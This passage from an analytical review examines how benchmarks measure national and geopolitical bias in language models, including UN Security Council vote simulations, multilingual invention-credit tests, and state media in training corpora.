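Asking the model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes had almost no effect. With 14 events and three runs of each, the rise from 81.0 to 83.3 percent is a difference of one answer out of 42. Across the other models and countries, the effects were small and inconsistent. But other prompts can change the answers. When Salnikov and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view 95 percent of the time.

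Exchanging the labels had a large effect, but it is hard to interpret. The most common answer was that both statements were wrong, which made up 76 percent of Llama-4-Maverick's answers. A model that relied only on the label would have switched to the other statement, and one that relied only on the content would have kept its original answer. Rejecting both statements may be correct. The American statement on the Greek Civil War, for example, praises the Truman Doctrine, the American policy of helping countries resist communism, so it is false when the prompt presents it as the Soviet view. The same problem arises with the bombs that Yemen doesn't have, except that exchanging the labels changes the historical record. Placing scenarios in the future avoids some, but not all, of these contradictions.

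### Which countries should use force

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had models advise governments. Experts wrote 400 scenarios with the placeholders "Actor A" and "Actor B", and replacing these with countries produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, and the model must recommend either accepting the border or sending troops to occupy the disputed area.

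When there were only two options, three of the seven models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The models also tended to recommend intervention abroad (including disaster relief as well as military action) less often to China and Russia than to the United States, Britain and India.

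Of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to measuring which actors a model predicts will act, because the options often include doing nothing. But the models gave advice, and a model might advise Russia against using force even if it predicts that Russia will use it. A government that follows this advice still has agency, because declining to fight is also a decision.

The swaps are also looser than those in *Poli-Bias*. The countries must fit the scenario, so the border dispute pairs the United States with Mexico, India with Pakistan and China with Russia. Occupying disputed land carries a very different risk against Mexico than against a nuclear power. Jensen and colleagues found largely the same results when they used only scenarios that all five countries shared, but the countries can still face different opponents within a scenario. At least two reviewers checked each scenario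 for language that might favour one option, but the study didn't measure how much rewording alone changes the answers. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### From a difference to its origin

A well-controlled swap can show that a model treats two names differently, but not where the model learned to do so. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain their results, and Abboud and colleagues list the training data, post-training and safety policies as possible causes. Neither study tested these explanations.

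Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, ran a country swap on seven models before and after post-training. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour after post-training. Testing only the finished assistant would have shown the same preference, and the obvious explanation would have been the Chinese text in its pretraining data. The before-and-after comparison points to post-training instead, but it doesn't entirely rule out the pretraining data, because base models may hold preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't bring out.

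## Choosing the standard: equal treatment or the historical record

Before testers can call an answer skewed, they need a reference standard, which is the answer they assume an unbiased model would give. One standard is equal treatment, which requires like answers when the stated facts are alike. Calling a base model "close to neutral" between two countries assumes this standard. Another standard is the historical record, which requires a model to predict that each actor will behave as it really does.

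The same answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Russia and France are two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution by voting against it. Suppose a model predicts that Russia will veto a draft resolution on Syria and that France won't. The answer fails the test of equal treatment because only the country's name differs. It does well against the historical record because Russia has vetoed many drafts on Syria, while France has vetoed nothing since 1990, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025).

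### Judging an act

Equal treatment suits tasks in which a model judges an act. If an army bombs an apartment building, the same law applies whichever army did it. The army's earlier bombings might help an investigator work out who dropped the bomb, but once that is known, they have no bearing on whether the act was a crime. *Poli-Bias* uses this standard.

The standard is also practical, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the two answers should match. It therefore works for invented countries and future wars. *PowerBench* (2026) applies it to requests that would shift power from one party to another, swapping the user's country with the target's and measuring the bias beyond what chance would produce. Models were biased against the United States in two kinds of request and in its favour in a third, because they reacted both to who was asking and to who the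 target was.

The argument for equal treatment is even stronger for individual people. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries. If the prediction matches the statistics, the model is unbiased in the sense that it describes the world correctly. It is still biased by the standard of a fair world, and a job applicant shouldn't be judged by a national average.

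The country swaps showed, though, that a model can pass an equal-treatment test while being equally wrong about both countries, and that an actor's name can carry real information about what the actor can do.

### Forecasting an act

When the task is to predict what a state will do, ignoring its name makes the prediction worse. In *UNSC-Bench*, Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni (2026) had 26 models predict the permanent members' votes on 469 drafts from 1947 to 2025. Their score gives equal weight to yes votes, no votes and abstentions, and is 1 if every prediction is right. Given only the text of the drafts, GPT-5 voted yes 95 percent of the time and scored 0.25 against Russia's record. When the prompt assigned it the role of Russia, it scored 0.79.

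This improvement is a bias by the standard of equal treatment, since the drafts were the same and only the assigned country changed. But nobody preparing for a vote would want the first set of predictions. Accuracy also rose with the models' general ability (correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across countries), which suggests that the models were using knowledge rather than prejudice. Models also did not do best on their home country. All five Chinese models in the main comparison predicted American votes better than Chinese ones, and GPT-5 predicted China's votes better than any of the five did.

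Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that historical votes are probably in the training data, so some of this accuracy may come from memorization. A stricter test would use votes held after a model's training ended.

Choi and colleagues choose the historical record as their standard for countries. They argue that states are strategic actors with different interests, so it is unrealistic to assume that they all behave alike. That is right for forecasts, but the same model may also have to give advice. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended force to the United States more readily than to China. This difference might be accurate as a forecast of what the two governments would do, but as advice it needs a better justification than how they have usually acted.

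Forecasts should differ between states, but they can still be unfair. If a model overstates how obstructive one state is and understates how obstructive another is, its errors favour the second. Equal treatment then applies to the errors rather than the forecasts, and testing for it requires a record of what each state did.

### Five tests with different zero points

Choi and colleagues built such a record from 722 Security Council resolutions and drafts, with their votes and meeting transcripts. They gave four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B) five tests about the permanent members:

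| Test | The model's task | Answer that counts as unbiased | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one is worse | Pick the more "irresponsible" or "uncooperative" of two states | A ranking calculated from votes | Favourability |
| Keywords | Rank the five states as contributors or worst actors on a topic | A ranking calculated from votes | Credit and blame |
| Vote simulation | Vote on a failed draft as one of the five states | The state's real vote | Predicted choices, which are close to agency |
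| False veto | Name the state that blocked a resolution that in fact passed | None, as every answer counts against the state it names | Who gets an act attributed to them |
| Headlines | Write neutral headlines about a failed draft | Headlines equally similar to ones written for and against a state | Favourability |

Only the vote simulation compares a model directly with what a state did. The headline test applies equal treatment, because the unbiased score is zero for every state whatever its record. The models saw how each state had voted, so if Russia vetoed the draft, an accurate headline would probably mention the veto and would resemble the critical headlines more than the supportive ones. All four models scored slightly below zero for Russia and slightly above it for France, and some of these differences may simply reflect accurate reporting.

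The rankings in the first two tests come from scored and weighted votes on failed drafts. A yes earns a state 0.5 points, an abstention 0 and a no −1. Choi and colleagues then multiply each yes by 1 − s and each no by s, where s is the share of drafts on that subject that the state proposed. They reason that a state's vote for its own draft is partly self-interested, while a no from a state that is active on the subject is a stronger sign of opposition.

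Suppose two states each vote yes 20 times and no 20 times. One of them proposed 10 percent of the drafts and the other 50 percent. Leaving aside some further weights, their scores are:

20 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 7

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −5

If two states vote identically, this method makes the one that proposed fewer drafts look far more cooperative. It also counts a yes vote as cooperation regardless of what the draft would have done. China ranks first by this method on four of the Council's eight functions and on six of seven topics. All four models ranked China lower than this method does on six of the functions and on at least six of the topics. The models may be biased against China, or the standard may favor China because it proposes few drafts.

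### Voting on 66 failed drafts

In the vote simulation, a model gains a point if it votes yes where the state really voted no, and loses a point if it votes no where the state voted yes. An error involving an abstention counts for half a point. A positive total therefore means that the model made the state more supportive than it was. These are the totals over 66 failed drafts, with an added column for an imaginary model that votes yes every time:

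| State | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3-30B | Always votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 22.5 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 | 33.0 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 24.0 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 | 30.0 |

The high Western scores may not reflect a bias toward the West, because a model that always votes yes would also get them, as the last column shows. Models do tend to vote yes, as GPT-5 did when it had no assigned country. When Choi and colleagues repeated the simulation for ten elected members of the Council, including Japan and Gabon, nearly all the scores were positive. But a tendency to vote yes can't fully explain the scores, because it would have given Russia the highest score of all.

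Opposite errors also cancel out in the totals. Each vote's score is the difference between the model's vote and the actual vote, with yes counted as 0.5, an abstention as 0 and no as −0.5. The total therefore depends on how often the model votes each way, not on which drafts it supports. Russia voted yes 32 times and no 32 times, and abstained twice, so a model that reversed every yes and no would score zero, the same as a model that got every vote right.

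Something similar happened with Mistral Small. *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same drafts, gives the vote counts behind the totals for three of the models. In Russia's role, Mistral Small abstained about 38 times, while Russia itself abstained twice, so the model got at least 36 of the 66 votes wrong. Its total of −4.8 still looks close to unbiased. The earlier study also compared the votes draft by draft, and on that measure Llama 3.3 scored 72 out of 100 in Russia's role, well above Mistral Small's 44.

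The no votes are more revealing than the totals. The United States voted no on 27 of the drafts and Russia on 32, a difference of only 5. GPT-4o-mini voted no 11 times as the United States and 63 times as Russia. For Llama 3.3 the figures were 8 and 29, and for Mistral Small 2 and 19. All three models exaggerated the difference between the two countries. Each cast fewer than half as many no votes for the United States as it actually cast. GPT-4o-mini also nearly doubled the number of Russian no votes, which accounts for most of its exaggeration. Because states choose how to vote, these results are fairly direct evidence about agency. The models played the United States as a state that rarely obstructs, which the record contradicts.

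It may be a weakness of less capable models, and none of the models discussed here is current. In the study by Choi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, voted no 29 times as the United States, close to the real 27. But it still voted no about 47 times as Russia.

### Who blocked a resolution that passed?

For the false-veto test, Choi and colleagues took the resolutions that had passed, told each model that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which member was most likely to have done so. Each model gave around 650 answers. This table shows how often it named each state, averaged over three runs. The last column counts the drafts that each state actually vetoed alone from 2013 to 2024, according to the *Security Council – Veto List* maintained by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library.

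| State | Mistral Small | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o-mini | Real vetoes cast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 584.0 | 442.0 | 351.3 | 239.7 | 19 |
| United States | 21.7 | 72.3 | 208.7 | 393.7 | 8 |
| China | 35.7 | 118.7 | 76.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| France | 12.7 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 |

Russia was the most common answer from three models, and the United States was the most common from GPT-4o-mini. No state vetoed any of these resolutions, so Choi and colleagues treat any concentration of answers on one state as bias against that state.

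This inference fails because the question is who the most likely culprit is. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to April 2026. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. Suppose someone picks one of these vetoes at random and asks a model who cast it. If the model has only the totals to go on, it should always answer Russia, which will be right 49 percent of the time. Answering in proportion to the totals would be right only 34 percent of the time. But a model that always answered Russia would get the worst possible score for bias against Russia.

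Specifying the subject of the draft changes the answer but doesn't solve the problem. From 2013 to 2024, the United States cast all six of the vetoes cast by a single state on the agenda item that covers the Palestinian question, and Russia cast 19 of the 21 on all other items. A model that followed this pattern would name the United States for every draft on the Palestinian question and Russia for every other draft. Its totals would then show how many resolutions the Council had passed on each subject, but very little about any bias for or against either state.

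Mistral Small's 584 answers are therefore compatible with a good knowledge of recent vetoes. GPT-4o-mini's 394 answers for the United States are harder to defend, because most of the resolutions the Council passes concern other subjects. They would fit the 1980s, for which the library's list has 46 entries for the United States and 4 for the Soviet Union. They also conflict with GPT-4o-mini's own simulated votes, in which the United States rarely voted no, so they didn't come from a fixed picture of the United States as either obstructive or helpful.

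### Asking for probabilities

A tester can distinguish a model that puts Russia's share at 51 percent from one that puts it at 99 percent by asking how probable it is that each state cast the veto. Repeating the original question wouldn't distinguish them, because both models should name Russia every time.

The 27 drafts that one state vetoed alone can serve as an example, with a score that works like the training loss: for each veto, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the state responsible. Here are four imaginary models that don't see the subject of the draft:

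| Model | Russia | United States | Likeliest culprit | Penalty over 27 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the record | 0.70 | 0.30 | Russia | 16.4 |
| Exaggerates Russia's share | 0.95 | 0.05 | Russia | 24.9 |
| Treats the two alike | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either | 18.7 |
| Exaggerates the American share | 0.35 | 0.65 | United States | 23.4 |

The first two models would give identical answers in the false-veto test, but the second model's probabilities overstate Russia's share by 25 percentage points, so it scores worse on the eight American vetoes. A model that gives the two states equal chances scores better than either model that exaggerates a state's share, but worse than the one that follows the record.

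Twenty-seven vetoes are too few to estimate Russia's underlying share precisely. If each veto were an independent draw, that share could plausibly be between about 52 and 84 percent, so a model that answered 0.60 would not be clearly biased.

The tester should also ask only about drafts that a state really vetoed, preferably after the model's training ended, because calculating the penalty requires knowing who cast the veto. On 17 September 2026, for example, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to let UN experts keep monitoring sanctions on Iran (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Because two states blocked that draft, the tester should ask for a separate probability for each permanent member instead of a single culprit.

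Adopted resolutions could still be useful if the tester looked at who abstained. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026) gives each member's vote on every adopted resolution up to January 2026. Russia is the obvious answer if it abstained and the other four permanent members voted yes. It would be much better evidence of a skew if the model still named Russia when France had abstained.

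Stories raise the same choice. If officials lead 60 percent of flood rescues, a model asked who probably led a particular rescue should always answer "officials". But if officials also lead every rescue in the stories it writes, those stories leave out the people who lead the other 40 percent.

### Who wrote the record

Even for Security Council votes, which are about as well documented as any act of state, the record depends on what one counts. Choi and colleagues treat every no vote from a permanent member as a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a no vote isn't a veto if the draft lacked enough yes votes to pass anyway. Russia and the United States cast similar numbers of no votes on the 66 failed drafts (32 and 27), but the library's list for the same years shows Russia vetoing 30 drafts, 11 of them together with China,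 and the United States vetoing 8.

A study of agency needs to distinguish vetoes from no votes on drafts that would have failed anyway, because only a veto controls the outcome. The United Kingdom voted no on 16 of the 66 drafts, but its vote never decided the result.

The totals also depend on which proposals are counted. *In Hindsight* (2026), from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, counts two American and two Russian vetoes in 2025. The library's list for that year includes the American vetoes but not the Russian ones, which were on amendments. Since 1946, 51 of the Soviet and Russian vetoes have blocked applications for UN membership. Without membership votes, the gap is much narrower, with the Soviet and Russian total falling from 156 to 105 and the American total from 94 to 87.

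The record doesn't always show who acted. The library's list includes two vetoes from private meetings, in 1953 and 1996, that it can attribute only to an unnamed state. The UK government paper mentions another, from 1950, known from the memoirs of Trygve Lie, then the UN's Secretary-General. A state can also control the outcome without voting, by threatening a veto that gets a draft withdrawn.

Nobody keeps a list outside such institutions. The Wikipedia study, for example, took its list of winners from one of the editions it was testing. A researcher who wanted to know how often residents, officials and aid agencies lead flood rescues would probably have to count them in news reports. Rescues by neighbours that no reporter saw would be missing from both the reports and the training data. A model that left the neighbours out would then match the reference standard, and the test would find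 no skew.

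## Asking the same question in different languages

Accounts of who did what differ between languages, as the Wikipedia editions showed, and most large models learn from text in many languages. Suppose a river floods on the border between Brazil and Uruguay. In the training data, 70 of 100 Portuguese reports credit the army with bringing the first boats, and 70 of 100 Spanish reports credit fishermen. The preceding words show which language the model is continuing, so its best prediction gives the army a probability of 0.7 in Portuguese and the fishermen a probability of 0.7 in Spanish. A user who asks in only one language might not find out that there is another account.

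Real models don't keep languages entirely separate, because they also generalise from similar text, so something a model learned from English pages can appear in a Portuguese answer. Actors who are famous everywhere should therefore appear in answers in every language, and actors who are famous in only one country should appear mainly in answers in that country's language.

### Who invented the radio?

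Russia honours Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio every year on Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 21 disputes like this one to test 11 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They wrote 1,380 prompts in 12 languages and gave each prompt to each model five times, which produced 75,896 usable answers. An LLM judge recorded which claimants each answer named, and a second judge agreed with it on 98.4 percent of these decisions.

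Most answers acknowledged the dispute, and only 4.6 percent presented one inventor as a settled fact. But the language of the question affected which names came up. This table shows how often answers named some of the claimants in the language of the country that claims them, and how often in the other 11 languages:

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Matching language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
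|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Edison | Light bulb, cinema | English | 84% | 84% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |

Popov's gain of 37 percentage points is by far the largest; the average gain was 6.3 points. Across all claimants, a matching language multiplied the odds of appearing by 1.80, after controls for answer length, the form of the question and the claimant's standing. At that rate, a claimant who otherwise appears in half of the answers would appear in 64 percent.

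That average probably understates the effect on ordinary questions. Only about 18 percent of the prompts were open questions ("Who invented the radio?"), and the rest offered two names to choose from. For the open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01.

Guey and colleagues conclude that models mention the powerful in every language and the less powerful mainly in their own. The Wright brothers, Bell and Newton fit this description, appearing in 98 to 100 percent of answers in any language. But so do Benz and Mendeleev, who aren't English-language figures. Edison and Tesla weren't already in nearly every answer, yet they didn't appear more often in English. Paulescu didn't appear more often in Romanian, and the chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele didn't in Swedish, although lesser-known national claimants like them should if the conclusion is right.

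The study used magnetic resonance imaging as a negative control because its three main claimants all have English as their matching language. Without rival claims from different language communities, the language of the question should make little difference. The three still appeared 2 to 4 points more often when the question was in English. Gains of that size may therefore have nothing to do with national memory, which casts some doubt on the study's smaller gains but not on Popov's.

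The obvious explanation is that Russian text mentions Popov more. Guey and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language as a rough substitute. Controlling for article length barely changed the effect of language (the odds ratio in that analysis fell from 1.59 to 1.50). But the length of one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how often a country's schoolbooks, newspapers and forums mention someone, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

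The study measured whether an answer names someone, which is a weak form of credit. An answer that calls Popov the true inventor and one that dismisses his claim both count as naming him. An answer has to mention an inventor to show him as having agency, but a named inventor may still have very little. "Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895" shows Popov acting, whereas "Popov was overlooked in the West" does not. To measure agency, coders would have to record what each answer says the claimant did.

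### When a model agrees with everything

Opinion questions have a further problem because some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. If a model agrees more readily in Chinese than in English, the difference could look political. Survey researchers address this with balanced keying, asking about both a proposition and its reverse so that the tendency to agree cancels out.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to tensions between the United States and China. Its current version covers the same 11 models as the invention study. One proposition is that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reverse is that it would do more to undermine it.

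Models answer on a scale from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2), with no neutral option. Agreement with the first statement favours the American position, so its score stays as it is. Agreement with the reverse favours the Chinese position, so its sign changes. The average of the two scores is the model's net position, and half the difference between them is its swing, which measures how far the answer depends on the form of the question. Three imaginary models show how this works:

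| Answer to the proposition | Answer to the reverse | Scores after the sign change | Net position | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agree | Disagree | +1, +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Disagree | Strongly agree | −1, −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A test with only the first statement would give the first two models the same score, although the first has merely agreed twice.

Mistral Small's results were close to the first row. Its answers averaged +1.22 before any change of sign, so it agreed with most statements, but its net position was +0.05, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Qwen3.6 Plus did lean towards China, with a net position of −0.73.

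Guey and colleagues report a swing of 0.22 for both models and conclude that the models are equally inclined to agree, but the equal swings don't show this. Within one topic, the swing is the same size as the model's average agreement, so Mistral's should be at least 1.22. The published figure is lower, apparently because they averaged over topics first. Agreeing with the main proposition counts as pro-American on four of the seven topics and pro-Chinese on the other three, so most of the agreement cancels out across topics. This cancellation affects the comparison of swings but not the net positions.

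### Developer, language and topic

The study collected 19,712 answers in English and Mandarin. The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. Asking in Mandarin instead of English moved all 11 models towards China's position, by 0.84 on average, which is about the same as the difference between the Chinese and American models. As a control, Guey and colleagues asked the questions in Portuguese, which moved the models by only 0.12, so most of the shift comes from using Mandarin rather than from using a language other than English. This would fit the idea that Mandarin training text, some of it from state media, contains more of China's side of these disputes.

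Topic explained 9.2 percent of the variation in the answers, the developer's country 9.1 percent and language 8.8 percent. These shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare; for example, language would have explained almost nothing if they had used only English and Portuguese. About a quarter of the variation was noise between repeated answers, and much of the rest came from differences between models from the same country.

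The averages also have some exceptions. On Taiwan, Grok 4.3 moved towards the American position in Mandarin, from 1.01 to 1.70, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved in the same direction by a smaller amount. The gap between American and Chinese models was widest on Taiwan (1.50) and almost disappeared on alternatives to the dollar (0.14).

These scores measure which side's position a model favours. Measuring agency would require different statements, such as "Residents did more than officials to rescue people after the flood" and the same sentence with "residents" and "officials" swapped. A tester could ask the model in each language whether it agrees with each statement, and a model that agreed with both would again score zero.

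Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found effects of language and developer using a more natural request. They asked 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supported (up to six). In a new conversation, the same model then rated how the description's writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive.

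In Chinese, the models were relatively negative about people critical of China. The differences were larger when both language and developer changed. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Each model also did the rating in the language of the description, so some of the difference between languages may come from how it rates rather than how it describes.

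This measures favourability rather than agency. A sympathetic description of an activist might include only what was done to them, such as an arrest, a trial and a prison sentence.

### How many people died in an airstrike

The language of a question can also affect an answer that should be a plain number. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish ones. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5 the attacker, date and place and asked 50 times in each side's language how many people had died.

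The model's death toll estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, it was also more likely to deny the strike or describe a different event. The reported figures for such answers are 50 in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and 0 in Kurdish. These are probably percentages, because counting such answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50 percent.

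The higher estimates were not more accurate. For the strikes that Steinert and Kazenwadel could trace in Arabic news, the reported deaths matched those in an international conflict database, while GPT-3.5's estimates in both languages were too high. The model seems to have confused individual strikes with better-known attacks or with totals for a whole war. The researchers found a Turkish-language news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes, which may explain why the model so often failed to recognise the event.

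So language affected the answers here partly because the model failed to retrieve the right fact and instead produced text that often appears near similar words. This should be less of a problem for models that have more factual knowledge or can search the web. A small check with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, still showed the same pattern, but both models are now old.

A death toll measures harm rather than agency, and the question already named the attacker. Some of the evasive answers are more relevant to agency. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, GPT-3.5 often described 13 Turks who died in a cave, an apparent reference to captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in 2021. Those answers reversed the roles in the question by presenting the Turkish side as the victim and the other side as the one who acted.

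Steinert and Kazenwadel also asked a more open-ended question about what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones and children's deaths six times as often, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" over six times as often. Both a child and a terrorist can be victims of an airstrike, but the word "terrorist" also implies that the person had done something before it.

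### Writing for the expected reader

A model might have access to the same facts in every language and select the ones that suit the reader. People who ask in Russian about radio have probably heard of Popov, and a good teacher would mention him.

Tailoring of this kind is sometimes reasonable. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points out of 10 when advising a student in English and 10 when advising one in Chinese. Someone who writes in Chinese may well be better off at Tsinghua than someone who doesn't. The study covered advice on universities, relocation and travel in six languages and found that models often favoured local options. By the study's measure, GPT-4's scores differed less between languages than GPT-3.5's for universities and travel but slightly more for relocation. These ratings of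 places and institutions don't show whom a model presents as acting.

Base models are one way to separate tailoring from the effect of the training text, because nobody has yet trained them to serve a user. Bladon and Bent ran their country swaps on models before and after post-training. All seven base models moved slightly towards China when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. The finished assistants varied much more, with Mistral moving strongly towards China and Qwen 2.5 moving away from it. On average, the assistants' shift was not significantly larger than the base models' (p = 0.66). Post-training therefore doesn't seem necessary for a language effect, although two of the base measurements are doubtful. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, and the GLM base model may already have received some post-training.

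Even this comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. People who write in Chinese mostly write for Chinese readers, so a base model that imitates their text also imitates how they tailor it to those readers.

Bladon and Bent also mixed languages within a prompt. For Mistral's assistant, putting only the scenario in Chinese had almost the same effect as putting everything in Chinese, while putting only the question in Chinese had a smaller effect. The scenario result is some evidence against tailoring, since the user was still asking in English. But in English, this model assigned only 9 percent of its probability to the two permitted answers, so the baseline is unreliable. For Qwen, the languages of the scenario and the question mattered about equally.

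A clearer test would tell the model who is asking and vary that separately from the language. A teacher in Toronto could ask in Russian who invented the radio, and a teacher in Moscow could ask in English. If the model mentions Popov mainly to the teacher in Moscow, it is adapting to its reader, but if it mentions him mainly when asked in Russian, the language itself matters more.

### Differences that translation adds

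Translation errors are least likely to affect the invention study, because "Who invented the radio?" is hard to mistranslate. An LLM judge might still recognise a Russian name more easily in Russian script. Among claimants whose matching language uses the Latin alphabet, and whose names are therefore spelled the same in most of the prompts, the odds ratio was 1.49, which is smaller than 1.80 but clearly above 1.

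Political statements are harder to match. In the US-China study, people checked the translations, but small differences remain. One English statement says that American sanctions over Xinjiang respond to "genuine human rights concerns", and the Mandarin version omits "genuine". Balanced keying doesn't remove this difference, because the word is missing from both the proposition and its reverse. The omission should make the American position easier to accept in Mandarin, so it can't explain a shift towards China.

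Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of the news agency AFP. The Chinese prompts therefore differed from the English ones in genre as well as language. A model may produce Xinhua's positions when it continues text in Xinhua's style, but might not when a user writes casual Chinese. Researchers could check this by translating the same scenarios into Chinese in the style of a forum post.

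A name can suggest a language even when the prompt is entirely in English. In another test, Bladon and Bent used invented countries. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most.

### Languages that leave out the doer

Languages also differ in how they usually describe an accident. If a girl bursts a balloon by mistake, an English speaker will often say "The girl popped the balloon", just as they would if she had done it on purpose. A Spanish speaker is more likely to say "Se le rompió el globo", roughly "The balloon burst on her", which mentions the girl but doesn't present her as the one who burst it. *The Role of Language in Expressing Agentivity in Caused Motion Events* reviews work by Fausey and Boroditsky and by Filipović that found this contrast between English and Spanish. For deliberate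 acts, speakers of both languages named the doer. The review also cites studies in which English speakers gave more prominence to the person acting and Japanese speakers more often used intransitive sentences.

Whether these habits affect thought is less certain. *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* describes studies for and against such effects, including Fausey and Boroditsky's finding that English speakers were better than Spanish speakers at remembering who had caused an accident. But in *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, English speakers remembered human agents less accurately than Japanese speakers did. *Typological encoding of agency constraints causal event cognition* reports that 32 Spanish and 22 Basque speakers described events similarly but judged responsibility differently. The Spanish speakers gave more weight to intention, and the Basque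 speakers to how far the person was involved. The groups were small, so something other than grammar could explain the difference.

Language models learn from what people write, so a language's habits of speech matter even if they don't affect how people think. A model answering in Spanish may leave out who caused an accident simply because that is normal in Spanish. These habits can't explain why Popov appears more often in Russian or why death tolls are lower in Hebrew. But they could distort a comparison of how often a model names the doer in different languages, especially for accidents such as a burst dam or a soldier's stray shot. The difference between languages should be smaller for airstrikes and police shootings, which are usually deliberate.

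Testers can account for grammatical differences between languages by swapping actors within each language and comparing the gaps. Suppose a model writing about accidental shootings omits the shooter in 20 percent of English sentences about police officers and 10 percent of those about civilians. If the Spanish figures are 40 and 30 percent, the model omits the shooter more often in Spanish, but the gap is 10 points in both languages, so it doesn't protect officers more in Spanish. If the Spanish figures are 40 and 20 percent, the gap doubles but the ratio stays at two to one, so testers would have to decide beforehand whether to compare differences or ratios.

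## State media traced from training data to chatbot answers

Models move towards China's positions when people ask in Mandarin, probably because of the Chinese text they were trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of Chinese text, state media, from an open corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. This took six studies because outsiders can't inspect or change the training data of ChatGPT or Claude.

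They call this text state-coordinated media. It consists of 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Both commercial and party newspapers printed the scripts.

### Copied passages in an open corpus

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls, for passages that also appear in these articles. The researchers compared five-word sequences and counted a web page as a match if its similarity to an article was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

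About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages, or 1.64 percent, matched state text. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. State text therefore makes up a much larger share of the training data about Chinese politics than the overall figure suggests.

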